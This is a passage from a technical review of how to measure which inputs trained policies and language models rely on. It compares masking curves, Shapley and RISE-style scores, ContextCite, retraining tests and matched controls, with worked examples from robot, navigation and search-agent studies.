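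The Shapley values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between showing the policy every token and showing it none. For $k$ copies of the T-Maze cue, $D_i(r)=0.5\,r^{k-1}$, because an extra copy helps only when all the others are missing. Integrating over $r$ gives each copy a value of $0.5/k$, whereas the single-token test can give a useful copy a value of zero.

If the policy instead needs all of $k$ pieces, each piece helps only when all the others are visible, so $D_i(r)=0.5\,(1-r)^{k-1}$. The Shapley value is again $0.5/k$. With four tokens, each copy or piece gets 0.125, even though hiding one copy has no effect and hiding one piece removes the cue's entire benefit. Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they don't show whether a policy could do without a token.

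The Banzhaf value is a simpler alternative. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it gives equal weight to every set of the other tokens. Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* that it corresponds to the midpoint, $r=0.5$, so estimating it takes only one masking rate. It doesn't separate copies from pieces either, since each token receives 0.0625 whether there are four copies or four pieces.

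Estimating Shapley values requires several masking rates. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) estimates them by sampling random sets. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) uses 11 equally spaced rates for up to 20 inputs and 21 for more. It computes the results at the lowest and highest rates exactly. For the rates in between, it spreads the samples across sets of different sizes, because masking inputs independently mostly produces sets close to the average size.

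### What the shape of the curve can reveal

With $k$ copies of the cue, the policy has to guess only if all of them are missing, which happens with probability $r^k$. Success is then

$$f(r)=0.5+0.5\,(1-r^k).$$

For pieces, suppose $k$ signs each show a zero or a one, and the goal is on the left if the number of ones is even. The policy needs every sign, so

$$f(r)=0.5+0.5\,(1-r)^k.$$

| Masking rate | One sign ($k=1$) | Four copies | Four pieces |
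|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 99.8% | 65.8% |
| 0.50 | 75.0% | 96.9% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 84.2% | 50.2% |

With a single sign, performance falls in a straight line as the masking rate rises. With several copies of the sign, it stays high and drops only at high rates, and with a sign split into pieces, it drops immediately and then levels off. An experimenter who tested only a rate of 0.25 would see almost no effect for the four copies, so finding no effect at a low rate is as weak as evidence that the tokens are unused as finding none after hiding a single token.

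Real policies may not detect every visible copy. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives the general formula for cases where any one of several unreliable contributors is enough. If the policy detects each visible copy with probability 0.8, success with four copies at $r=0.5$ is 93.5% instead of 96.9%. Hiding only one particular copy lowers success by about 0.3 percentage points, a drop that would take a very large number of episodes to measure.

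At $r=0$, the curve's second derivative $f''(0)$ is twice the sum of the pairwise interactions $I_{ij}$. The two-copy curve is $1-0.5r^2$, so $f''(0)=-1$, which is twice its interaction of $-0.5$. At higher masking rates, the second derivative also reflects redundancy among larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes an index that averages a pair's interaction over all masking rates. For three copies of the cue, this average is $-0.25$ per pair, although the ordinary interaction is zero.

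But the curve sums over all tokens, so opposite bends can cancel. Imagine a maze with two junctions, each worth half the reward. Two identical signs show the way at the first, and two signs that must be read together show it at the second. The average score is

$$0.5+0.25\big[(1-r^2)+(1-r)^2\big]=1-0.5r,$$

exactly the straight line of a single sign. The curve alone can't reveal that this policy uses four tokens in two different ways.

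Distribution shift can also produce similar shapes. Suppose only one sign matters, but the experimenter also hides 20 irrelevant tokens at rate $r$, and each missing one has a 10% chance of making the policy guess. Success is then $0.5+0.5(1-r)(1-0.1r)^{20}$, or 73%, 59% and 53% at the three rates in the table. These results look like those of a policy that needs two or three pieces.

Distribution shift from masking can also look like redundancy. If a network works with a few tokens missing but fails when most are, its score will stay high and then collapse as more tokens are masked, even if none of them held useful information. DART kept 95% of its Road Runner score with a quarter of the screen masked and 35% with half masked, which could reflect redundant screen tokens, a failure at high masking rates, or both.

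The formula for $f(r)$ also assumes that each token is masked independently, but some experiments hide an exact fraction of the tokens instead. If the four copies are the only tokens, hiding exactly half always leaves two, so success is 100% rather than 96.9%.

### One mask for the episode or a new one at every step

The experimenter can draw one mask for a whole episode or a new mask at every step. If the policy has memory, the two methods can give very different results at the same masking rate.

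Suppose one sign stays in view for ten steps, and $r=0.75$. With a fixed mask, the policy never sees the sign in 75% of episodes, so it succeeds 62.5% of the time. With a new mask at every step, the probability that the sign stays hidden for all ten steps is $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, and a policy that remembers the sign after seeing it once succeeds 97.2% of the time. Redrawing the mask at each step has the same effect as showing the policy ten copies of the sign, so the formula for copies applies with $k=10$.

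A policy without memory that turns after the tenth step scores 62.5% with either kind of mask, because only its last view of the sign matters. In this maze, the difference between scores with the two kinds of mask therefore shows how well a policy combines what it saw at different times. In a game with many decisions, even a policy without memory may do better with redrawn masks, because an enemy hidden at one step may be visible at the next, while the policy can still react.

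A fixed mask tests whether the policy needs a particular part of the screen at all, while a redrawn mask tests whether it can cope with intermittent gaps. Redrawing the mask also adds flicker, which a network that compares frames may process as movement. Scores by masking rate are hard to interpret without knowing which kind of mask produced them.

If a policy rereads its context window, the experimenter can decide whether to hide the token for step 1 just once or again at each reading. Both methods give the same success rate if the policy uses the sign only when it turns at the junction, because only the last reading affects the turn. Deciding again at each reading helps a policy that moves to one wall as soon as it sees the sign, because it needs to see the sign only once on the way.

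An evaluation with fixed masks also needs many of them. Running 100 episodes with one mask measures $v(S)$ for that mask but gives a poor estimate of the average $f(r)$. With four copies and a masking rate of 0.5, one mask in 16 hides all four on average, so 20 random masks have a 27% chance of never hiding all four. Drawing a new mask for each episode is usually better.

### From random masks to a score for each token

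The curve $f(r)$ describes the tokens as a group, but the same masked runs can also produce a score for each token. One of the best-known methods comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, who wanted to find the parts of a picture that an image classifier uses. They showed the classifier many randomly masked versions of the picture and recorded its confidence in a particular answer. Each pixel's score is the average confidence over the masks that left it visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) spells out:

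$$\text{score}_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{output}\mid i\text{ visible}\big].$$

In a picture of sheep, the resulting map showed that the network recognised only the white sheep and mistook a black one for a cow.

The RISE score of token $i$ exceeds the overall average $f(r)$ by $r\,D_i(r)$, so ranking tokens by their RISE scores ranks them by their average effect at that masking rate. With four copies of the T-Maze cue and $r=0.5$, each copy scores 100% and a useless token scores 96.9%. A small experiment could easily miss this 3.1-point difference.

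Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a coarse grid, enlarged it smoothly and shifted it at random, so that it hid neighbouring pixels together. They avoided masking pixels independently because small changes to many single pixels can make a classifier's confidence swing wildly. Hiding neighbouring pixels together probably also reduces the problem of copies, since they are often nearly the same. Petsiuk and colleagues also warn that masks can add false evidence. For example, if an oval region of a picture appears on a plain background, the classifier may call it a balloon.

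RISE remains useful because it needs no access to the network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks per image as a baseline for judging explanation methods that depend on a network's design.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies random masking to language models. To find which sentences of a document led to a given answer, it deletes a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and computes the probability that the model still gives the original answer. It repeats this with different deletions, then fits a linear model that predicts the answer's probability, on a logit scale, from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that few sentences matter.

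In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, whereas testing each sentence separately would have taken 98 deletions. Each random deletion gives some information about all the sentences. The number of deletions needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter, and only slowly with the document's length.

Measuring a policy's success rate would take more runs than measuring a language model's probability for a fixed answer. A single calculation gives that probability, but one episode yields only a success or a failure. With 400 episodes at $r=0.5$ and an average success rate of 75%, the standard error of each token's effect is about 4.3 percentage points. This is still efficient because every episode provides data on all the tokens. Testing 20 tokens separately would leave only 20 episodes for each.

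A linear model can't represent redundancy. Over the four possible masks of two copied signs, the best linear fit gives each sign a coefficient of 0.25. It predicts 62.5% success with neither sign visible, 87.5% with one and 112.5% with both, but the true values are 50%, 100% and 100%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their method would struggle when many sentences contain the same information. They recommend setting aside some random deletions to check the linear model's predictions. In this example, the 112.5% prediction would reveal the problem because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

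### Later tests of these scores

Yuan and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by running ContextCite on their documents. When the fact had a copy, the named source received only about a third of the score it received without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source without copies. ContextCite had split the score among them, so someone who looked only at the top few passages could miss the fact.

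*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that does this kind of scoring with much less computation. AT2 uses random deletions on training examples to learn how well each attention head indicates what the model uses. It then scores a new answer by combining the heads' attention weights accordingly, with no further deletions. Its scores were about as accurate as those from methods that make many deletions for every answer. But AT2 still predicts the effect of deleting several sources by adding up their individual scores, so it probably has the same problem with copies.

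Testing one source at a time can go wrong more abruptly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that deletes each part of the context separately and compares how much the answer's log-probability drops. If no deletion lowers it, the rule attributes the answer to the model's training. But if the context held two perfect copies of the information the model used, deleting either one would have no effect, and the rule would wrongly credit training. If the copies were slightly imperfect, the rule would divide each tiny effect by their total, so differences that are mostly noise could decide the outcome.

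Abbas and colleagues used their altered passages to test whether such methods can distinguish between answers that came from the context and answers that came from training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.507 for Qwen2.5-7B, with a 95% interval from 0.413 to 0.605. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.541. The test included only 35 answers from training, and ContextCite was not designed for this purpose. Still, the result fits the researchers' explanation that deleting a passage has little effect whenever the model has another source, regardless of which source it used.

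A better method compared the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without context. It averaged 0.79 across the six models, but it mostly detects which answers a model can produce without context. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original answers without any passages, yet when the passages gave a false value instead, it answered with that value in 191 of those cases.

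## Does a fall in performance mean that the task needs the information?

A trained policy can fail when it loses information that its task doesn't require. The policy in the maze, for example, relied on its memory and did not use the second sign at the junction. Masking its memory measures how much the policy relies on it, but to learn whether the maze requires memory, the experimenter also has to train a policy without memory.

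### Two losses and four outcomes

As before, $\pi$ is the original policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the same network with some information masked. Let $\pi'$ be a new policy trained without that information. The evaluation-time loss is the reliance $J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)$, and the retraining loss is $J(\pi)-J(\pi')$. Either loss can be large or close to zero.

| | No retraining loss | Retraining loss |
|---|---|---|
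| Evaluation-time loss | The policy relies on the information, but can be replaced by one that doesn't | The policy relies on it, and the task may need it |
| No evaluation-time loss | Neither the policy nor the task needs it for this score | The information helped training, or the retraining went badly |

In the bottom-right outcome, the masked policy still does well, so there is a good policy that doesn't use the information, and retraining failed to find it.

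The same reasoning limits what both experiments can prove. Let $J_0^*$ be the best score that any policy can reach without the information. The masked policy and the retrained one both act without it, provided the replacement carries none of the hidden content, so neither can score above $J_0^*$. Therefore

$$J(\pi)-J_0^*\;\le\;\min\big[\,J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi),\;J(\pi)-J(\pi')\,\big].$$

The left side is the part of the original score that no policy can reach without the information. Both experiments give only an upper limit on it. If either loss is near zero, the task doesn't need the information for a score that high. If both are large, a third policy might still do better without the information, so the proof that the task needs it has to come from the task itself, as it does in the plain T-Maze.

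The limit also applies only to the score that $\pi$ achieved. If a T-Maze policy never learned to use the cue, both losses are zero, even though a better policy would need the cue.

### Kitchen robots that relied on two seconds of history

In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran both experiments on a robot policy. The policy compresses everything the robot observes at one moment into a single token, and a transformer reads up to ten of these tokens, covering about two seconds. The researchers trained 50 versions on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening drawers and moving food from a counter to a sink. The versions covered five model sizes and five amounts of data, with two random seeds for each combination.

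They then gave the trained policies less history. With only the current timestep, the success rates of all 50 fell by 3.5 to 22.2 percentage points. With two timesteps, all 50 rates fell by 1.4 to 15.1 points. With five, the changes ranged from a 2.3-point drop to a 1.9-point gain, so the policies relied mainly on the last second or so.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the kitchen tasks need a second of memory, perhaps for judging how things move, by training new policies on shorter histories. They did this for one model size (219 million parameters) and one amount of data (300 demonstrations per task). The table gives averages over two training seeds, with 1,150 episodes in each evaluation.

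| Timesteps of history | Success, trained on ten | Success, trained on this many | Imitation error, trained on this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.87% | 47.22% | 0.149 |
| 2 | 35.35% | 47.70% | 0.148 |
| 5 | 47.61% | 50.74% | 0.138 |
| 10 | 48.25% | 48.25% | 0.132 |

Limiting the input to a single timestep lowers performance by 20.4 points when done only at evaluation, but by 1.0 point when the policy is retrained with that limit. The two policies trained on one timestep differ by 0.9 points, so a loss of 1.0 is hardly evidence of any loss. The policies trained with longer histories rely heavily on them in tasks that can be done nearly as well without them.

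However, the ten-timestep policy may be the wrong reference. A policy that receives ten timesteps could ignore the oldest five, so the best possible ten-timestep policy is at least as good as the five-timestep one. The loss from having no history is 3.5 points when measured from 50.74%. History may therefore help a little, but far less than the masking test suggests.

The fall to 27.87% is also surprising because the ten-timestep policy had been trained to predict actions from single observations. In each training window, it predicted actions from the first observation, then from the first two, and so on up to ten. The windows started at random points, so the first observation often came from the middle of an episode. But only a tenth of the policy's training predictions used a single observation, whereas all of them did for the policy trained on one timestep. Some of the 20-point loss may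 reflect this difference in training.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the history used in training largely shapes how much a policy depends on history. They retrained at only one model size and one amount of data, so applying this conclusion to other combinations is a plausible extrapolation.

### How training creates unneeded reliance

The last column of the table shows that imitation error, the distance between the policy's actions and an expert's on recorded episodes, keeps falling as the history grows. But success peaks at five timesteps. Lengthening the history from five timesteps to ten reduced the error on 20 of the 23 tasks, while success fell on 15 tasks and rose on seven. The longer history evidently helped the policy predict the expert's actions without helping it do most of the tasks.

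One explanation is causal confusion, in which an imitation policy learns to respond to something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that include the light can learn to brake whenever the light is on, which matches the driver's recorded actions well. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the view of the road, and drives better.

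A policy's own previous action can mislead it in the same way. Chuan Wen and colleagues studied this in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Experts tend to repeat their previous action, and a policy can often infer that action from a few past observations, so copying it is an easy way to predict the next one. In a 90-step T-Maze, a policy that starts walking and then repeats its previous action agrees with the expert at every step except the turn, so it is about 99% accurate on recordings but never reaches a goal.

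The retraining loss can be negative for inputs like these. The copying policy depends on its previous action, so masking that action would change its behaviour, but a policy trained without it would probably do better.

*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this account. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues trained close to 200 robot policies of a common type called Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. In a simulated task called Square, with 50 demonstrations, longer histories lowered the error on both training and held-out demonstrations but also lowered the success rate. This result comes from one training run per setting and one of the architectures they tested.

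The researchers suspect that the policy overfits to a small dataset and that its errors then compound once it acts on its own. But ordinary overfitting should raise the error on held-out demonstrations, and here that error fell. Causal confusion would explain the drop, because a misleading cue is just as informative in held-out demonstrations by the same expert. Agarwal and colleagues note, however, that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to Diffusion Policy. One could test whether a trained policy copies its previous action by giving it a history that implies a different previous action and checking whether its next action changes to match.

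More data reduced the problem. With 200 demonstrations, the drop on Square was no longer statistically significant, and on an easier lifting task longer histories did not hurt performance with any amount of data. Mixing history lengths in training also helped. One version used the full history for 80% of the training examples and a random shorter one for the rest. Another started with short histories and gradually added longer ones. With little data, policies trained on mixed lengths did as well with long histories as the best short-history policies.

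### Sorting blocks with a short memory

Yang and colleagues also tested Blocks Ranking, a task in which history matters more. The robot has to put a row of three coloured blocks in a target order. In the demonstrations, it presses a button and then cycles through three swaps: middle and right, left and right, left and middle. It presses the button after each swap and stops when the order is correct.

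The current view doesn't show which swap comes next. If the blocks start in the order 3-2-1, the demonstrator swaps the middle and right blocks. If they started in the order 3-1-2 and the first swap produced 3-2-1, the demonstrator next swaps the left and right blocks.

The researchers trained one policy with up to 608 timesteps (about 146 seconds) of history and tested it on the same 100 starting conditions with shorter windows. One swap and button press takes about 28 seconds.

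| Timesteps visible | Seconds | Official success | Strict success | One-swap episodes | Five-swap episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 608 | 146 | 95% | 94% | 24 of 24 | 15 of 16 |
| 288 | 69 | 92% | 92% | 24 of 24 | 15 of 16 |
| 128 | 31 | 59% | 49% | 24 of 24 | 3 of 16 |
| 64 | 15 | 38% | 27% | 24 of 24 | 0 of 16 |
| 32 | 8 | 28% | 24% | 24 of 24 | 0 of 16 |

The last two columns count official successes. Every one-swap episode succeeded even with eight seconds of history, so the robot could still grasp, move and place blocks. With 32 timesteps, 61 of the 72 failed episodes contained exactly one correct swap. The policy tended to put a block down in the wrong place and then stall, so the failures weren't only due to choosing the wrong swap.

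The official check depends on the final positions of the blocks, the robot's open gripper and the button, not on how the blocks got there. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted strict successes, in which the robot had to follow the demonstrated sequence and place every block accurately. The difference matters most with 64 timesteps (15 seconds) of history, where nine of the 18 four-swap episodes passed the official check and none passed the strict one. Without the strict count, the policy would have appeared to follow the procedure in those nine episodes despite the short history.

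Yang and colleagues don't report retraining a policy on short histories for this task, so we don't know how much performance it would lose. The argument that the task needs memory rests on the demonstrated procedure, in which identical views call for different swaps. This shows that a policy needs memory to follow the demonstrated sequence, but not that it needs memory to sort the blocks. If the target order looks the same in every episode, a policy could in principle choose each swap from the current view and pass the official check, though it couldn't learn to do this by copying these demonstrations.

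Unfamiliar inputs may also cause some of the failures. In the final stage of training, every history began near the start of an episode, whereas a short window usually begins in the middle. This probably isn't the main cause, because with 288 timesteps the policy still passed 54 of the 62 episodes that needed three or more swaps, and those episodes last longer than the 69-second window.

The result also depended on which policy was tested. An earlier version, trained with an ordinary loss, got the blocks into the target order in 99 of 100 episodes but officially succeeded in only 13, usually because it didn't press the button far enough. Masking could have lowered that version's official success rate by at most 13 percentage points, however much its sorting depended on memory.

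### When retraining misleads

A retraining comparison is reliable only if the policies on both sides are trained well. Agarwal and colleagues built a task in which a robot pushes a block from one of two places to the centre, moves away, and then pushes it back to where it came from. Like the T-Maze, this task requires remembering one bit. Yet with 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories did worse than policies with short ones. Based on those policies alone, one would conclude that memory hurts performance, even though the task can't be done reliably without it.

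The policies with long histories had failed to learn to push. When they returned the block to either place, they usually chose the right one. With 48 or 96 demonstrations, success rose with the length of the history, as expected.

In a second version, the robot grasps a brick instead of pushing a block. Policies with four or eight timesteps of history often failed to return the brick to either side, even with more data. Such a short history didn't show whether the robot was moving to the centre or back, so the policies kept switching between the two, and the jerky movements led to collisions and failed grasps. The pushing task avoids this problem because the robot's position on one side of the block shows which way it is going. The retraining loss in the grasping task therefore reflects poorer control as well as wrong choices of side.

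These results come from single training runs, and in simulation each reported success rate is the best among several saved versions of a policy. The differences between short and long histories are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

### Old return tokens in a Decision Transformer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that a Decision Transformer needs only the latest of its return-to-go tokens. If $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go (the reward still to come) at step $t$ and $r_t$ the reward received there, then

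$$\hat R_t-\hat R_{t+1}=r_t.$$

A series of return-to-go tokens contains the latest target and the rewards already received. In the standard model of partial observability, these past rewards add nothing, because past observations and actions are enough to estimate the hidden state as well as possible. This assumption can fail, for example if a T-Maze gave a small reward on the first step whenever the goal was on the left. The older return tokens could then hold the cue.

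To test the argument, the researchers blocked attention to every return token except the latest. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, where scores ranged from about 36 to 109, the scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5. In the number puzzle 2048, the score stayed at 0.93.

The paper doesn't specify whether the old tokens were blocked in an already trained network or a new network was trained without them. If the network was already trained, the test shows that it hardly relied on the old tokens for its score and, by the inequality above, that the tasks didn't need them for a score that high. If a new network was trained, the test shows only that the tasks didn't need the old tokens for that score, and the original network might still have relied on them.

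Wang and colleagues also claim that the old return tokens harm performance, but this test supports that only weakly, since blocking them raised the score by just 0.4 on average. Their own design, which removes return tokens from the sequence and applies the latest one directly to the network's output, raised it by an average of 7.7. On one dataset, their design raised the score from 68.3 to 99.4, while blocking raised it by 0.8. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the new way of using the latest return.

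Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, argue that a Decision Transformer's actions hardly depend on the target return. They show that return tokens receive little attention. Stronger evidence comes from the agent's behaviour in one environment, where it earned far more than requested whatever target they set. Hiding all the return tokens from an agent like this might reduce its total reward very little. The same tokens could matter much more if the agent were scored on how closely it hit a requested target, and a policy that used them properly would score better.

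### Web agents trained without notes

Retraining tests of language-model agents raise a further difficulty, because the agent both writes and reads the tokens. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, trained agents to complete tasks on copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. The training examples came from a stronger model, which wrote down its thinking, a plan and a memory note before each action. The agent sees only the current page and its own earlier responses, so it loses anything from previous pages that it didn't write down.

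Ishmam and Marino trained the same four-billion-parameter model eight times, always on the actions but with different combinations of the other tokens.

| Tokens in training, besides actions | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Thinking | 25.9% |
| Memory | 25.2% |
| Planning | 29.5% |
| Thinking and memory | 30.7% |
| Thinking and planning | 32.4% |
| Memory and planning | 35.9% |
| All three | 38.5% |

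Removing planning lowered the full agent's performance by 7.8 points, removing memory lowered it by 6.1, and removing thinking lowered it by 2.6. Memory notes alone raised performance by only 1.9 points, but they raised it by about 6 when the agent also wrote plans, perhaps because a note is more useful when its purpose is clear.

The test set has 103 goals, and the researchers ran each agent three times. Even if the 309 attempts were independent, the standard error of a difference would be almost four points. The loss from leaving out thinking could easily be chance, and the loss from leaving out planning is only about two standard errors. Elsewhere, the paper reports 16.5% for the same model trained on actions alone and 32.7% for actions with thinking, on what appear to be the same sites. These figures differ from those in the table by about seven points, in opposite directions, which is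 as large as the effect of leaving out a whole kind of token.

Memory notes made no clear difference on tasks that span several sites, where one might expect them to matter most. Agents trained without the notes succeeded on 50.7% of these tasks, compared with 49.3% for the full agent. The agent's plans and thinking also remain in its history, so they may have contained the same facts as the notes.

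Without memory notes, the model gets fewer examples of what to keep track of, no longer writes a note before acting, and has no note to read later. The 6.1-point drop doesn't show which of these changes matters, or whether the full agent reads its notes. The researchers' error analysis gives some reason to doubt that it does, since the most striking failure they found was that the agent's actions didn't match what it had just written. Blanking the trained agent's notes would test whether it relies on them.

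### Is a retrained model the right comparison?

Sara Hooker and colleagues made retraining a well-known test for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), tests methods that rank pixels by their importance to a network. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test pictures, trains a new network, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than it does after removing random pixels. Several popular methods did no better than random.

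New networks trained on pictures with 90% of the pixels removed at random still classified most of them correctly, while the original network did far worse on the same pictures. Much of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from inputs it had never learned to handle.

Research on language models includes a similar pair of experiments. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) examined how trained recurrent models used ordinary text by altering the text they were given. The models used about 200 words of context on average, but were insensitive to word order beyond the nearest 50 or so. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (Joe O'Connor and Jacob Andreas, 2021) instead trained transformers on altered text, to measure how much it could still help a model that had learned to read it. Shuffling the words within distant sentences,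 or deleting everything but the nouns, removed less than 15% of the information that the models could use.

Retraining produces a different model, which is a serious problem for ROAR because it is meant to judge explanations of the original network. Suppose that every picture contains two copies of a clue, and that the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation would point to the first copy. But when the experimenter removes that copy and retrains, the new network learns to use the second, so accuracy stays the same and ROAR rates the correct explanation as bad.

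People usually defend retraining by pointing out that masking a trained policy's inputs makes them unfamiliar, which may itself lower performance. That is a good reason to distrust losses measured at evaluation time, but a retrained network still isn't evidence about the original. Retraining is appropriate when the question is whether any policy can do the task without the information. A company that wants to know what its robots will do if a camera fails tomorrow should mask the camera in the policy it has, but it should train a new policy if it is deciding whether to build the next robot without that camera.

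## Is the change caused by the missing content or by the masking itself?

Suppose a T-Maze agent turns the wrong way after an experimenter greys out the video frames that showed the cue. The agent may have needed the cue, or the grey frames themselves may have caused the error, since it never saw any in training. In that case, greying out any other part of the video might have caused the same error. To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs control edits that disturb the history in a similar way but leave the cue intact.

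The table lists, in order of strength, three such controls and a final test that changes the cue. In the original episode, the goal is on the left.

| Edit to the history | What a policy that uses the cue should do | Explanation this result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Hide equally many tokens, chosen at random | Turn left | Losing that many tokens does harm, whatever they contain |
| Hide an equally long stretch of empty corridor | Turn left | Any long gap does harm |
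| Insert the cue frames from another episode with the goal on the left | Turn left | Foreign frames, or the joins around them, do harm |
| Insert the cue frames from an episode with the goal on the right | Turn right | The policy is confused and guesses |

The first two edits are matched controls, and the other two use a donor episode. Masking random tokens is a weak control for video because neighbouring frames are nearly the same. If the cue is in view for ten frames, hiding those ten removes it, but hiding ten random frames out of 120 mostly leaves short gaps between similar frames. A policy could perform well with short gaps and still fail with one long gap, even if the hidden frames contained nothing useful.

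The last edit is the strongest test because it predicts a particular new action. One episode isn't enough, since a guessing policy turns right half the time, but it would turn right in five out of five episodes only about 3% of the time.

It is tempting to measure reliance by subtracting the loss under a matched control from the loss when the cue is hidden. The intact score cancels:

$$\big[J-J_{\text{cue hidden}}\big]-\big[J-J_{\text{control}}\big]=J_{\text{control}}-J_{\text{cue hidden}}.$$

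Comparing success when the cue is hidden with success when irrelevant content is hidden can understate how much the policy relies on the cue. Suppose the intact policy scores 100%, but any long gap makes it guess in 40% of episodes, and half its guesses are right. Hiding empty corridor then gives 80% success, and hiding the cue gives 50%. The difference is 30 points, but losing the cue lowers success by at least 50 points even without the harm from the gap, because no policy can do better than 50% without the cue. Both kinds of harm make the policy guess, so they overlap, and subtracting one from the total doesn't isolate the other.

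### Object words, direction words and random words

In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, an early study with careful controls, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested nine trained agents that follow written directions through photographs of a building or a city. They replaced either all the nouns in the instructions or six direction words ("left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop") with a mask token. As a control for each test, they hid an equal number of random words and averaged the results over five runs.

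The table shows the average share of its original success that an agent lost. R2R has short indoor routes, RxR has longer indoor ones, and Touchdown takes place on city streets.

| Dataset | Object words hidden | As many random words | Direction words hidden | As many random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R (4 agents) | 29% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| RxR (2 agents) | 40% | 29% | 34% | 12% |
| Touchdown (3 agents) | 25% | 38% | 69% | 18% |

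Indoors, hiding either kind of word hurt performance more than hiding random words, but hiding random words was also surprisingly harmful. For EnvDrop, an agent tested on R2R, hiding object words reduced its success by 36%, and hiding random words reduced it by 31%. Without the random-word control, one would probably have attributed the whole loss to the missing object words.

Outdoors, the agents' performance fell less when object words were masked than when random words were. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these agents understand object words poorly. That conclusion is less certain because the random mask can hide direction words, which the outdoor agents depend on heavily. In the paper's example of this control, the random mask hides two of the instruction's three direction words. An average Touchdown instruction has about 93 words, of which 16 refer to objects and six give directions,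 so hiding 16 words at random removes about one direction word.

Choosing the control words only from the rest of the instruction would avoid this problem, but many of those words would be "the", "and" or "down", which an agent can easily do without, so object words would look important by comparison. Hiding the same number of tokens doesn't control for their salience, meaning how much they stand out or how much they tell the agent. Reporting both controls is probably the most informative option.

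The outdoor comparison is also noisy for one agent, VLN-Transformer, which completed only 16% of its routes. Its success rate fell by a relative 6% without object words and 15% without random words, a difference of about 20 of 1,400 routes.

*Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023) reports that certain leading navigation agents rely only on the nouns in their instructions. That can't be true of navigation agents in general, because in the earlier study, hiding direction words reduced every indoor agent's performance more than hiding random words did.

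*Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) masked words during both training and testing. In this setup, masking object words made almost no difference. Masking direction words lowered performance significantly, but it remained fairly high. The paper suggests that the agents learned to infer the missing directions from context or repeated information.

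Zhu and colleagues also masked parts of the photographs. Six indoor agents lost 5% to 24% of their success when the researchers painted over the objects mentioned in an instruction, and 3% to 20% when they painted over the same number of random objects. For each agent, the loss with random objects was at least 60% as large as the loss with mentioned objects. This is weak evidence that the agents match a word such as "piano" to the object in view, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that the agents do so reliably.

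### Rewarding an agent for using evidence

A random-span control can also test a training method that uses masking. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIPO, a method for training search agents, which are language models that look up passages before answering a question. CIPO rewards an agent when its next step depends on the passages it has just retrieved. This is meant to stop the agent from deciding on an answer first and then searching only to confirm it.

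Let $a$ be the next step, consisting of $m$ tokens of reasoning and search query, and let $h$ be everything before the retrieved passages $E$. Guo and colleagues compute the probability of the same step twice, once normally and once with all attention from the step to the passages blocked, written $\tilde E$:

$$s=\frac{1}{m}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid h,E)-\ln\pi(a\mid h,\tilde E)\big].$$

A positive score means the passages made the step more likely. The average of this difference over all the steps the agent might take, before the division by $m$, is the KL divergence between its normal and masked behaviour. The training reward combines $s$ with a reward for correct answers.

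The score can miss some dependence on the passages. If the agent's reasoning names a city from the passages and its search query repeats the name, the second mention is easy to predict from the first, even with the passages hidden.

To check whether masking arbitrary text would work as well, Guo and colleagues trained three more agents with the same answer reward but hid something else when computing $s$. They estimated how often each agent's reasoning depended on passages that supported the correct answer and how often on irrelevant ones. The table gives the results for a three-billion-parameter model. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer.

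| Text hidden when computing the reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Evidence selectivity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random span of equal size | 35.0% | 34.5% | 2.1 | 0.382 |
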